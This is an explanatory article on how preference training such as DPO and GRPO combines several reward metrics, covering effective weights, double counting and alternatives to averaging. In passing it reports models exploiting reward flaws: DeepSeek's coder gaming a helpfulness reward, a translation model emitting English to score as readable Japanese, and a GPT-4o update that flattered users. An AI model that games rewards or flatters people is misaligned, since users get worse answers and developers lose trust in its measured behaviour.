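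*Shaping Explanations* (2025) is a counterexample. It trained models to write explanations and used GPT-5-nano to compare them. A reward for similarity of meaning did best. Adding ROUGE, which rewards shared words, lowered the Elo rating by 12.1 points, and using ROUGE alone lowered it by 47.3. The 12.1-point drop is tiny, equivalent to losing about 52% of direct comparisons, but there was no sign that adding ROUGE helped.

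### Removing one reward at a time

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used PPO and three learned rewards to train a model to answer questions from supplied passages. One reward penalised irrelevant or repetitive text, one penalised factual errors, and one favoured complete answers. They then repeated the training, leaving out a different reward each time.

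| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | **0.825** | 0.266 | **44.29** | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | **0.742** | 38.52 | 179 |
| Without factuality | **0.716** | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 94 |

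Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered briefly and directly and made more mistakes than before training. Relevance and completeness conflict here, largely because they have opposite effects on answer length, as in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues.

The full combination scores highest on only one of the three rewards, but it has the best ROUGE score. ROUGE wasn't a training reward, so it is a more independent check than the other three scores. It fell most when the relevance reward was missing, by almost six points.

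When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 and kept the other weights fixed, factuality on the test set rose from 0.760 to 0.860, but relevance fell from 0.637 to 0.425. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the weights made little difference in their social task, where the rewards supported one another.

### Language consistency in DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek knowingly accepted a small side effect when it rewarded its reasoning model for keeping to one language. During reinforcement learning, the model tended to mix languages while working through a problem. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, so a 100-word chain of reasoning with 90 words in that language would earn 0.9.

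The developers tested this reward on a 7B model. The model's language became less consistent during training without the reward, but stayed consistent with it. Maths performance was comparable with the reward, and coding performance was slightly worse. The developers kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

*Think Natively* (2025) found a similar trade-off in a 1.5B model for multilingual reasoning. Without a language-consistency reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English. In both cases, the extra reward lowered accuracy and was worthwhile only because the developers also cared about which language the model used.

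When DeepSeek trained a model with a learned reward for helpfulness, the model got worse at competitive programming as its helpfulness score rose. The developers attribute this to the model exploiting flaws in the reward, and they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. The combined model also did well in most offline evaluations and in a trial with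 a small number of users, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said only that it focused too much on short-term feedback. It supports neither explanation with an experiment that removes only the new reward, so the memory or data changes may have caused much of the sycophancy.

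The explanation is plausible, since a new reward reduces the relative influence of the existing ones unless developers raise the older rewards' weights. But even a full single-metric ablation might have missed the problem, because an ablation reveals side effects only on qualities that someone measures, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

### Patterns across the studies

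Training on a metric nearly always improved it, with PickScore as the clearest exception. Side effects were common and often lopsided, and several came from length or copying. Whether they helped or hurt depended on the task, and sometimes on the model. For example, *MO-GRPO* (2025) trained two models to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of the same two rewards, translation quality and readability. Readability rose by 0.03 in both models. Quality stayed at 0.68 in Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 0.59 to 0.57 in Llama3-8B.

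Combining rewards worked best when each one supported the outcome the researchers cared about most. For example, maintaining a good relationship helps in a negotiation, and covering the evidence helps in finding an explanation. Adding a reward for something else, such as the language of the reasoning, tended to make the main outcome slightly worse.

The results also match what each study set out to promote.

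| Study | Combined reward compared with single rewards | Its role in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Better on the goal than any single reward | Proposed method |
| *CEDAR-GRPO* | More accurate than correctness alone | Proposed method |
| *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* | More accurate than either reward | Proposed method |
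| *GrammarRL* | Some mixture better than either reward on every task | Proposed method |
| Tamboli and colleagues | Raw sum not the best on any metric | Baseline to beat |
| Tang and colleagues | Less accurate than the accuracy reward alone | Baseline to beat |
| *Shaping Explanations* | Rated slightly below the best single reward | Alternative to the preferred reward |

Counting wins across these papers is a poor way to judge averaging, even if every paper reported its results fairly. Researchers naturally propose a combination when it works on their task, and they tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than a baseline. The tutoring study is more informative because Scarlatos and colleagues used the average as their own method and still reported that single metrics beat it on several measures.

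## What does an average of metrics really weight?

An average gives every metric the same nominal weight, but not the same influence on which response wins. A metric has almost no influence if the candidates score nearly the same on it, and two metrics that rise and fall together act partly like one metric with double weight. In the tutoring study, the three yes/no metrics probably decided most of the preference pairs, which may be why averaging helped Acts and Correctness most.

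*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a study of composite indices such as university league tables, explains that the ratio of two nominal weights is an exchange rate. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 on one metric makes up for a loss of 0.1 on any other. But people mistake the weights for measures of how much each metric matters.

### Effective weight

The effective weight of a metric is the share of the variation in the combined reward that comes from that metric. If metric k has score rₖ and nominal weight wₖ, the combined reward R is the sum of wₖ × rₖ over all the metrics, and

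effective weight of metric k = Cov(wₖ × rₖ, R) / Var(R)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.

The effective weights always sum to 1. The weighted scores wₖ × rₖ add up to R, so their covariances with R add up to Var(R), and dividing by Var(R) gives 1. If the covariances used the bare scores rₖ instead, the effective weights for an average of seven metrics would sum to 7.

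Paruolo and colleagues trace the measure to work on psychological tests by Stanley and Wang in 1968 and 1970. They object that an effective weight can be negative, so it isn't a true share of the variance. Their own measure equals the squared correlation between a metric and the total when the relationship between the two is linear. It is never negative, but the values don't sum to 1. For reward metrics, a negative effective weight is useful because it shows that the combined reward tends to favour responses that score low on that metric.

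Because DPO and GRPO compare only responses to the same prompt, the variances and covariances have to come from such responses too.

### Metrics with different spreads

An average might combine two uncorrelated metrics. One is a yes/no metric that half of the responses pass, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The other has a standard deviation of 0.05. The variances are 0.25 and 0.0025, so the effective weights are 0.25/0.2525 and 0.0025/0.2525, or 99% and 1%.

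Hu and colleagues give an example with four responses and three rewards, one on a much larger scale than the other two. The variance of the larger-scale reward alone is 91.1% of the variance of the sum. Including its covariances with the other rewards, its effective weight is 93%, and each of the other two has a weight of about 3%.

The translation experiments in *MO-GRPO* added up scores for quality and readability. With Sarashina, a 3B model, the readability scores consistently had the larger standard deviation, and training raised readability from 0.70 to 0.86 while lowering quality from 0.66 to 0.62. With a 3B Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and quality fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The Llama model eventually stopped using Japanese characters, and one of its outputs was a simple English paraphrase that scored 0.99 for readability.

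The difference in spread can't be the whole explanation, because the formula also has an obvious flaw in that it rates English as very readable Japanese. Training also didn't always make the translations worse overall. In comparisons scored by a judge model, the trained Llama's translations beat the original Llama's only 35.6% of the time, but the trained Sarashina's beat the original Sarashina's 66% of the time.

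Effective weights also change as the model changes. If a share p of responses pass a yes/no metric, its variance is p × (1 − p), which is largest when half of them pass and approaches zero when almost none or almost all do. The coding reward that Hu and colleagues used gives a nominal weight of 0.60 to passing all tests and 0.25 to running without an error. Before training, 61.4% of the 0.5B model's programs ran and 1.75% passed all tests. If those chances were the same for every problem, and these were the only two rewards, running would have an effective weight of 69% and passing 31%, even though running has the smaller nominal weight. This fits the results of ordinary GRPO, which improved running far more than passing, though passing was so rare that the model would have had little to learn from under any weighting.

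The usual fix is to standardise each metric by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every metric then has a variance of 1, and the 99% and 1% in the first example become 50% each. In the image experiment by Tamboli and colleagues, the sum of normalised scores did better than the sum of raw ones.

But a narrow spread sometimes means the candidates are about equally good, and standardising then magnifies trivial differences or noise. Standardising also gives rare successes very large scores. If 5% of responses pass a metric, each pass scores +4.4 and each failure −0.2.

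### Double counting

Standardising doesn't help when metrics overlap. Suppose three standardised metrics have equal weights, the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with both. Each metric's effective weight is its variance plus its covariances with the other two, divided by the variance of the sum of all three.

| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Row total | Effective weight |
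|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 39.6% |
| Metric 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 39.6% |
| Metric 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20.8% |

The first two metrics measure nearly the same thing, and together they have 79% of the influence. *Chapter 6 Weights*, which discusses an index of inclusive growth built from 27 indicators, calls this risk "double counting". It also notes that even indicators without explicit weights have implicit ones.

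Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who averages standardised scores for publications, teaching and administration. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to both, the squared correlation with the average is 0.66 for each of the first two and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as research, although the formula treats them equally. (Effective weights show a smaller gap, 39% against 23%.)

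A developer can compensate by changing the nominal weights. If the metrics measure three separate qualities that happen to occur together, weights of 0.725, 0.725 and 1 make sense, because in the grid above they would give each metric an effective weight of one third. If the first two metrics measure a single quality, weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 make more sense, because they would give those two a combined 49% and the third 51%. The correlation is the same in both cases, so the developer has to decide which case applies.

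Changing the weights doesn't always give each metric its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues examined six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that the assigned weights hardly ever matched influence as they measure it. In most cases, because of the correlations between components, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the importance that the developers had stated.

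### What DPO keeps of the average

Effective weights describe variation in the combined score, but DPO uses only pairs of responses whose scores differ by more than the threshold, and only which response in each pair scored higher. A metric's influence can therefore be much larger or smaller than its effective weight.

In the earlier example, half of the responses pass the yes/no metric, so two candidates tie on it half the time. Without a threshold, the uncorrelated metric with a standard deviation of 0.05 then determines which candidate wins. It therefore determines the result for half of all pairs, despite an effective weight of 1%.

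A threshold of 0.1 on the average nearly removes the narrow metric's influence. Two candidates that tie on the yes/no metric form a pair only if they differ by more than 0.2 on the narrow one, which is four of its standard deviations. If its scores follow a bell curve, this happens in about 0.5% of ties, so the narrow metric determines only about one pair in 200. The threshold filters out any metric with a small enough range, even if its differences are not noise.

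Losing the gap sizes also matters when a model can't order all its pairs correctly at once. Suppose one change to the model would put two pairs in the right order and a third in the wrong order. If the first two have gaps of 0.11 and the third has a gap of 0.5, the change makes the model rank more pairs correctly but moves it towards responses with a lower average score. DPO training can't account for this because its labels leave out the gap sizes.

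### The average in the tutoring study

Scarlatos and colleagues write that they can average their metrics because all lie between 0 and 1. A shared range makes the sum meaningful, but it doesn't give the metrics the same spread.

With seven metrics, two candidates' averages differ by more than the threshold of 0.1 if their differences on the individual metrics add up to more than 0.7. A yes/no metric on which the candidates differ contributes a full point to that sum, or 0.143 to the average. This is enough to form a pair unless the candidate that loses on that metric scores at least 0.3 higher in total on the other six. To win the pair, that candidate would have to score more than 1.7 higher on those six.

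Without a yes/no difference, the differences in Knowledge, cosine similarity, ROUGE-L and tutor response must add up to the 0.7. In the fractions example, where the pupil answered "5/8 divided by 1/6?", the tutor-response scores span only 0.036, which moves the average by at most 0.005. The Knowledge scores span 0.25, which moves it by at most 0.036. Even together, these two differences are too small to form a pair.

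The four simulated turns from that example can stand in for four candidates:

| Simulated turn | Yes/no metrics passed | Total of the other four metrics | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5/8 divided by 1/6" | 3 | 3.06 | 0.865 |
| "5/8" | 2 | 2.26 | 0.608 |
| A full solution, ending in 4/15 | 1 | 2.28 | 0.469 |
| "8/5" | 1 | 1.89 | 0.414 |

Five of the six pairs pass the threshold. The exception is the pair of the full solution and "8/5", the only two turns that tie on every yes/no metric. The same pattern holds across all 28 pairs of the eight different turns that nine models wrote at this point in the dialogue. The 22 pairs that differ on a yes/no metric all pass the threshold, and the turn with more yes/no matches always wins. The six pairs that tie on every yes/no metric all fail. Here the average works as a count of yes/no matches, and the other four metrics don't change any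 label.

The effective weights among the four turns in the table are far from equal, although each nominal weight is 14.3%.

| Metric | Effective weight |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 34.7% |
| Errors | 32.4% |
| ROUGE-L | 23.7% |
| Cosine similarity | 10.2% |
| Tutor response | 0.2% |
| Acts | 0% |
| Knowledge | −1.2% |

Acts has no influence because all four turns do the same kind of thing. Knowledge has a slightly negative weight because the full solution scores highest on it but ranks third on the average. These turns came from different models, including GPT-5 mini, so the weights would be different for four candidates from the SFT model. Errors would usually have much less weight because the SFT model rarely makes the pupil's mistake.

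The average probably includes some double counting too. Scarlatos and colleagues describe six dimensions of pupil behaviour but measure language use with two metrics, so it gets two sevenths of the nominal weight. Every Errors match also counts as a Correctness match, so it adds 0.286 to the average.

The paper doesn't specify how the average treats metrics that don't apply, such as Correctness after a tutor's greeting. This can't change which candidate has the higher average, because whether a metric applies depends on the real pupil's turn, which is the same for all four candidates. But it can change how many pairs pass the threshold. If the average skips such metrics, it covers six when the pupil was right and five when the tutor asked no maths question. A difference on one yes/no metric then separates two candidates' averages by 0.167 or 0.2 instead of 0.143. If the average counts them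 as zero, the gap stays at 0.143. A single yes/no difference exceeds the threshold in every case, but skipping metrics would let more pairs from small talk pass.

This probably explains why some metrics gained more than others. On the full test set, DPO on the average of the metrics raised the 3B model's Correctness and Acts scores most and barely changed Knowledge, cosine similarity and tutor response. The Errors score fell, which is consistent with that metric having little influence on most turns.

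Raw gains are biased evidence for this, because a metric with a narrow range can't rise by much however well training works. It is fairer to compare each gain with the best that any single-metric run achieved on that metric. By that measure too, the averaged model did much better on Acts and Correctness than on tutor response and Knowledge, though the differences may be partly chance. Scarlatos and colleagues could test the idea directly by counting how many of the 4,703 pairs each metric decided, or by standardising the metrics and repeating the run.

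### When the best average is Pareto-optimal

If every weight is positive, any model that achieves the highest possible weighted sum lies on the Pareto front, even if the effective weights are not what the developer intended.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that x has the highest weighted sum, but some achievable y scores at least as well as x on every metric and better on at least one. The sum for y minus the sum for x is

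w₁(y₁ − x₁) + w₂(y₂ − x₂) + … + wₙ(yₙ − xₙ)

No term is negative and at least one is positive, so y has a higher sum than x. That contradicts the assumption, so no such y exists. The proof fails if a metric has zero weight, because y could be better on only that metric.

This argument holds for a Pareto front of any shape, but it doesn't establish whether the winner is a good compromise. It also applies only to a true maximum, which a short DPO run like the one in the tutoring study is unlikely to reach.

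The shape of the front determines whether a developer can reach every point on it by choosing suitable weights. Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two metrics. All three are Pareto-optimal, since none is at least as good as another on both metrics. With weights w and 1 − w, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. One of the first two sums is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the third response, even though it may be the only one people would want.

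*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) studies this problem in small reinforcement-learning tasks. In one, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures lie further away. Each treasure is a Pareto-optimal trade-off between value and travel time, but the front they form curves inwards, as in the example with three responses, so the treasures between the nearest and the furthest are hard to find with weighted sums.

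Shah and Jeewa compare weighted sums with Chebyshev scalarization, which sets an ideal slightly above the best score seen on each metric and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights of 0.5, the largest shortfalls of the three responses are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so this rule picks the balanced one. They note that Chebyshev scalarization isn't guaranteed to end at a Pareto-optimal solution, and they found that the success of both rules depended heavily on the task and the shape of its Pareto front.

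### Mixing responses

If a model is judged by its expected scores, the third response in the three-response example isn't on the front, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it. A language model doesn't have to give the same response every time. If it gives the first response half the time and the second half the time, its expected scores are (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both metrics. More generally, when a model can mix responses freely, its achievable expected scores include every point on the straight line between any two achievable points. The front then has no inward curves, and every point on it has the highest weighted sum for some set of weights.

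Equal weights still don't select the even mixture, because the first response, the second and every mixture of the two have the same average, 0.5. Under DPO's underlying objective, the best possible model mixes tied responses in the same proportions as the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, the reward is the average score, and β is 0.1. The best possible model's probabilities are then proportional to e⁵, e⁵ and e⁴. The first two responses get 42% each and the balanced one gets 16%, less than half of its original share.

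That is acceptable if good average scores across many responses are enough. But a child who asks why ice floats gets only one answer. If half of the model's answers are accurate but incomprehensible and the rest are clear but wrong, no child gets a useful one, even if both averages look good. When each response needs to be balanced, maximising expected scores is the wrong objective, and the inability of a weighted sum to select (0.4, 0.4) is a real defect.

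The reply also assumes that the model can mix different responses to the same prompt. The simulated students always write the most likely next token, so they give only one response to each prompt. They can still favour one metric on some prompts and another on others, which restores some of the benefit of mixing when scores are averaged over the test prompts. A small network, or one that the drift penalty keeps close to its reference model, may also be unable to produce the best mixture. In those cases the front of achievable scores can curve inwards, and no set of weights will reach some of the compromises on it.

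## How can preference training combine metrics without averaging scores?

Developers can combine the metrics when they label the pairs, when they compute the loss, or after training. The methods differ most in how they handle pairs on which two metrics disagree. Some avoid changing the model on those pairs, some pick a winner by another rule, and one adds a new response meant to beat both original responses. Most of the methods beat related ones in their own papers, but only majority voting was tested outside a toy problem against DPO on pairs built from combined scores.

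Two of the earlier answers about floating ice make a good test case, with accuracy and clarity as the only metrics.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a long paragraph on hydrogen bonds and density | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B: water spreads out as it freezes, so ice is light for its size | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

A scores higher on accuracy, but B scores higher on clarity and on average, so DPO on averaged scores would push the model towards B. To describe the other methods, let d be the log-ratio for A minus the log-ratio for B. As before, z is the number inside DPO's sigmoid. Here it equals β × d, which is positive if the model has moved towards A.

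### Adding the losses

Loss weighting gives each metric its own DPO loss and adds them up. With weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on clarity, the loss on this pair is

loss = −w × log sigmoid(z) − (1 − w) × log sigmoid(−z)

The slope of the loss with respect to z is sigmoid(z) − w, so the loss is lowest where sigmoid(z) = w. With equal weights, this minimum is at z = 0, where the model stays at the reference. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy, it is at z = 1.39. How far the model moves from the reference depends on β. The odds of A over B grow by a factor of 4 at β = 1 and by a factor of about a million at β = 0.1.

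The size of each lead no longer matters. With equal weights, the pair counts as a draw even though B's lead on clarity is more than twice A's lead on accuracy.

On a conflicting pair, the gradients of the two losses cancel at z = 0, where they are −0.5 and +0.5. Li and colleagues write that the losses themselves are negatives of each other, but neither loss is ever negative, and both equal 0.69 at z = 0. If the losses were negatives, the pair would have no effect under equal weights, and any other weights would push the model towards one answer without limit. In fact, the pair limits how far the model moves towards either answer. If other training data has moved the model to z = 1, the accuracy loss still pushes towards A with a strength of 0.27, but the clarity loss pulls back with a strength of 0.73. The mistake doesn't undermine their experiments, which found that conflicting data makes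 the results worse.

Loss weighting needs no reward model and takes about as much compute as ordinary DPO, but each new set of weights requires another training run. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline for their own methods.

### A margin from the second metric

Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, brings the second metric's scores back in. It uses the same goal as DPO, with a weighted sum as the reward. For the best possible model, the difference in reward between A and B equals β × d, just as in DPO:

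w × (accuracy difference) + (1 − w) × m = β × d

Here m is the clarity score of A minus that of B, or −0.5. Solving for the accuracy difference gives

accuracy difference = (1/w) × (β × d − (1 − w) × m)

The Bradley–Terry model turns this difference into the probability that A wins on accuracy. MODPO therefore puts the right-hand side inside the sigmoid and trains on the preference pairs for accuracy. At w = 1 the margin disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO on accuracy. A smaller w gives the margin more weight.

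The sign of m affects how hard the pair pushes the model towards A. If clarity also preferred A, m would be positive, and the model would have to move further towards A before the loss became small. Here m is negative, so the loss starts lower, as if the model had already moved part of the way towards A. The table gives the number inside the sigmoid at the start of training and the resulting push towards A, measured as the slope of the loss with respect to β × d.

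| Weight on accuracy | Clarity margin m | Inside the sigmoid | Push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | +0.5 | −4.5 | 9.89 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | +4.5 | 0.11 |

With a weight of 0.1 on accuracy and 0.9 on clarity, a pair on which the metrics agree pushes the model 90 times as hard as one on which they conflict. But the conflicting pair still moves the model slightly towards the answer that is harder to understand, because the weights never change the direction of the push.

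That seems to contradict the theory that this training gives the best model for the weighted reward, but the theory assumes noisy labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an accuracy difference of 0.2 means that people would choose A only 55% of the time. With labels in that proportion and equal weights, the loss is lowest at β × d = −0.15, which is a move towards B. When the labels come from a metric instead, A wins every time, so the loss no longer has its minimum at that value.

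Zhou and colleagues mention a variant that would suit exact scores better. If no preference data exist, the method can use randomly labelled pairs instead and put all the real metrics into the margin. The loss is then lowest when β × d equals the weighted difference in scores, so training preserves the size of score differences, which ordinary DPO discards.

The main MODPO experiment used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. In one version, two existing reward models supplied the labels and also graded the results. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, and better than those of loss weighting and merged models. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can be harmless by refusing to answer.

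MODPO also used much less compute than reinforcement learning. Training one model took 4.0 GPU-hours instead of 13.8 on the safety task, and 9.4 instead of 34.0 on a task with long answers. These figures exclude training the reward model that supplies the margin. Developers can train that model once and reuse it for every set of weights, and they don't need one for rule-based metrics.

### Merging separately trained models

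DPO soups averages the parameters of two DPO models, one trained on the accuracy pairs and the other on the clarity pairs. If the accuracy model ends at z = 2 on the ice pair and the clarity model at z = −2, a merged model with equal shares of each should have z near 0, and one with an 80% share for accuracy should have z near 1.2.

This holds only if z changes in proportion to the network's weights, which is at best roughly true for small changes. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three possible responses and a tiny two-layer network. The network multiplies the weights of its two layers, so a specialist model with a one-third share in the merger keeps only one ninth of its effect. No choice of shares reproduces the best model for the weighted reward tested in the paper.

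Merging saves compute because it needs only one training run per metric, and each new mixture after that takes almost no extra compute. Scarlatos and colleagues had already trained six single-metric models from the same SFT model for their ablation, so they could have tried merging them without further training.

Developers can also keep the networks separate and mix their predictions. Each model scores every possible next token, and the decoder uses a weighted average of those scores. Mixing one token at a time approximates the best model for the weighted reward. DPO's ideal accuracy model multiplies the reference probability of each response by the exponential of accuracy/β, and the ideal clarity model does the same with clarity. Raising the two models' probabilities for a whole response to the powers w and 1 − w and multiplying them gives, up to rescaling, the reference probability times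 the exponential of the weighted reward/β, which is exactly the probability under the best model.

In tests by Li and colleagues on BeaverTails and HelpSteer, this decoding method, called MOD, beat MODPO, DPO soups and loss weighting. But every specialist model has to run for each token, so MOD shifts computation from training to use.

### Voting on each pair

Majority voting changes only the preference labels. It labels the response that scores higher on more metrics as preferred, and training then uses ordinary DPO. The ice pair is a tie with two metrics, but adding brevity as a third metric makes B win two to one.

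Voting takes no more compute than averaging, and a metric with a large scale can't dominate the result. But even the smallest difference counts as a full vote, and two metrics that measure the same thing get two votes.

The method would change the tutoring data considerably. In the fractions example, averaging formed no pair from the full solution and "8/5" because they tied on all three yes/no metrics. In a vote, those ties would not count, and the full solution would win three to one, with knowledge, cosine similarity and ROUGE-L in its favor and tutor response in favor of "8/5". The yes/no metrics decided nearly everything under averaging, but the four continuous metrics would often outvote them in a vote. A separate threshold for each metric would keep tiny differences from counting.

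In the image experiment by Tamboli and colleagues, voting beat adding the raw or normalised scores on all four metrics. This is the most relevant comparison for choosing between voting and averaging, but it tested an image generator rather than a language model, and a vote among four metrics can end in a tie.

A stricter rule keeps only the pairs on which all metrics agree. It would drop the ice pair, which loss weighting with equal weights would use to keep the model near the reference. The remaining pairs contain no information about how to trade one metric for another.

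### Generating a better response

Li and colleagues try to remove the conflict by adding a third response that beats both originals. For the ice question, it might be "When water freezes, its molecules lock into a pattern with gaps, so ice takes up more room than the water it came from." If this response, C, scores higher than A and B on both metrics, then "C beats A" and "C beats B" are correct labels for both accuracy and clarity.

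Their method, called SIPO, has five steps:

1. Train one DPO model per metric.
2. Generate new responses to the prompts with conflicting pairs, mixing the models' predictions in several proportions.
3. Ask the models to criticise each response and rewrite it.
4. Score the candidates with the trained models themselves, and keep a response only if every model rates it above both originals.
5. Train each model further on pairs in which the new response wins, with an extra term that makes it imitate that response.

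On BeaverTails, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on 54% of pairs, 2,500 conflicting examples yielded 2,102 new responses. Li and colleagues report average gains of 2.1 on helpfulness and 3.0 on harmlessness. The baseline for these numbers is probably MOD, which they use in their chart of average gains, though they don't say so. The scores come from two reward models with different scales, so 3.0 isn't necessarily the larger improvement, and they describe the gain on BeaverTails as mostly in helpfulness.

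The new responses only partly achieved their purpose. For BeaverTails, separate reward models used for evaluation rated them much more harmless than the originals, but on average 0.4 points less helpful than the originals that won on helpfulness. The filter relies on the trained models' own assessments, which evidently differ from those of the evaluation models. Filtering still helped, since replacing it with a random selection of rewritten responses hurt results more than skipping the rewriting step did.

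Better training examples might improve a model even if conflict weren't the problem, so Li and colleagues also applied the method to pairs without conflicts. It brought no improvement there and sometimes did worse than MOD, which supports their explanation. But if C is better on every metric, it also has a higher average score, so a developer could add such responses to the candidates and keep averaging. The study doesn't test that combination.

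### Adjusting the update direction

Loss weighting adds up the metrics' gradients, and the sum can improve one metric while making another worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look for a nearby direction that is better for both. Their method, RACO, builds on an earlier algorithm called conflict-averse gradient descent. At each training step it does the following:

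1. Compute a separate DPO gradient for each metric, and their weighted sum.
2. Among all directions within a set distance of that sum, find the one that does most for the metric that would improve least. This amounts to adding a correction made from a new mixture of the metrics' gradients.
3. Cap each metric's share in the correction at the weight that the developer gave it.
4. Update the model with the corrected direction.

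This method can't improve both losses on the ice pair alone, because both depend on the same number z and their gradients point in opposite directions. With equal weights, the model stays at the reference. The method can help only when a batch contains pairs whose gradients don't all lie on one line.

The cap in step 3 prevents the correction from overriding the developer's priorities. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts on which two metrics disagree completely, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95. Without the cap, the correction gave a share of 0.69 to the metric that was supposed to count for 5%. After 100 steps, the losses were:

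| Method | Loss on the 5% metric | Loss on the 95% metric | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Correction without the cap | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Correction with the cap | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The capped version made the most progress in its first step, but loss weighting ended with the lowest weighted loss. The rule sigmoid(z) = w implies that 0.20 is the lowest value possible here. Chen and colleagues prove that, when training on the full dataset with small enough steps, any point where their method settles is a stationary point of the weighted loss. Their method therefore settles at the same kind of point as loss weighting but takes a different path to it. The path can still matter because fine-tuning usually stops early and a large network has many such points.

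The RACO paper tested its method on 92,858 pairs of summaries, with quality and conciseness as the objectives, which conflicted on 60% of the pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, loss weighting and AMoPO (a 2025 method that needs no reward model) improved an 8B model's preference for the better summary but not for the shorter one. RACO improved both. On a conflicting pair, the paper's two preference measures always add up to 1, so any rise in the total must come from pairs on which quality and conciseness agree. RACO may therefore work by learning more from those pairs rather than by resolving the conflicts.

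On safety questions, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of the same two baselines for four models. RACO's win rates ranged from 53% to 77% with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and from 47% to 71% with equal weights. The percentages are consistent with 166 comparisons per result, so a win rate must exceed about 58% to be clearly better than even. Four of the eight win rates at each weighting exceed that threshold.

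The method needs no reward model, but it must compute a gradient for each metric at every step. It also has a setting that loss weighting doesn't, the permitted distance from the weighted sum. Chen and colleagues tried several values and chose between 0.4 and 0.8 depending on the model.

### Weights as an input

All the methods that use weights during training need a new run for each set of weights. A weight-conditioned model avoids this by taking the weights as part of its input. The ice pair then becomes several training examples that don't contradict each other. If the prompt gives accuracy a weight of 0.8, A has the higher weighted score, 0.78 against 0.72. If it gives accuracy a weight of 0.2, B has the higher score, 0.78 against 0.42. The preference switches from B to A when the accuracy weight rises above 5/7.

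Rewards-in-Context puts reward values in the model's input text. MO-ODPO (Gupta and colleagues, 2025) puts the weight on each metric in the prompt and trains with online DPO. PARM (2025) trains a single reward model, conditioned on those weights, to guide another model's text generation. With these methods, one training run can serve many users with different priorities, but a single network has to learn all the trade-offs. A developer who needs only one fixed compromise, for example to build a simulated pupil, gets little from this flexibility.

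### Floors for secondary metrics

Agnihotri and colleagues object that weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" are hard to interpret. Their method, MOPO, maximises one primary metric while keeping the others above a minimum. It uses win rates, meaning the chance that the model's response beats a comparison response on a given metric.

Suppose the comparison response to the ice question is A half the time and B the other half, and that a response ties with itself. A then has a win rate of 0.75 on accuracy and 0.25 on clarity, and B has the reverse. If the developer requires a clarity win rate of at least 0.6, the model has to give B at least 70% of the time. Giving A the other 30% of the time keeps accuracy as high as that requirement allows.

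The solution has a familiar form. The new probability of each response is proportional to

reference probability × exp[ (accuracy win rate + λ × clarity win rate) / τ ]

where τ limits drift from the reference model, as β does in DPO. The multiplier λ rises while clarity is below its floor and falls when there is room to spare. With τ at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the floor of 0.6 requires λ = 1.17. A value of 1 would give B only 50% of the time, and a value of 1.5 would give it 92% of the time. Few developers could guess the right number, but many could say how often an answer should be clear.

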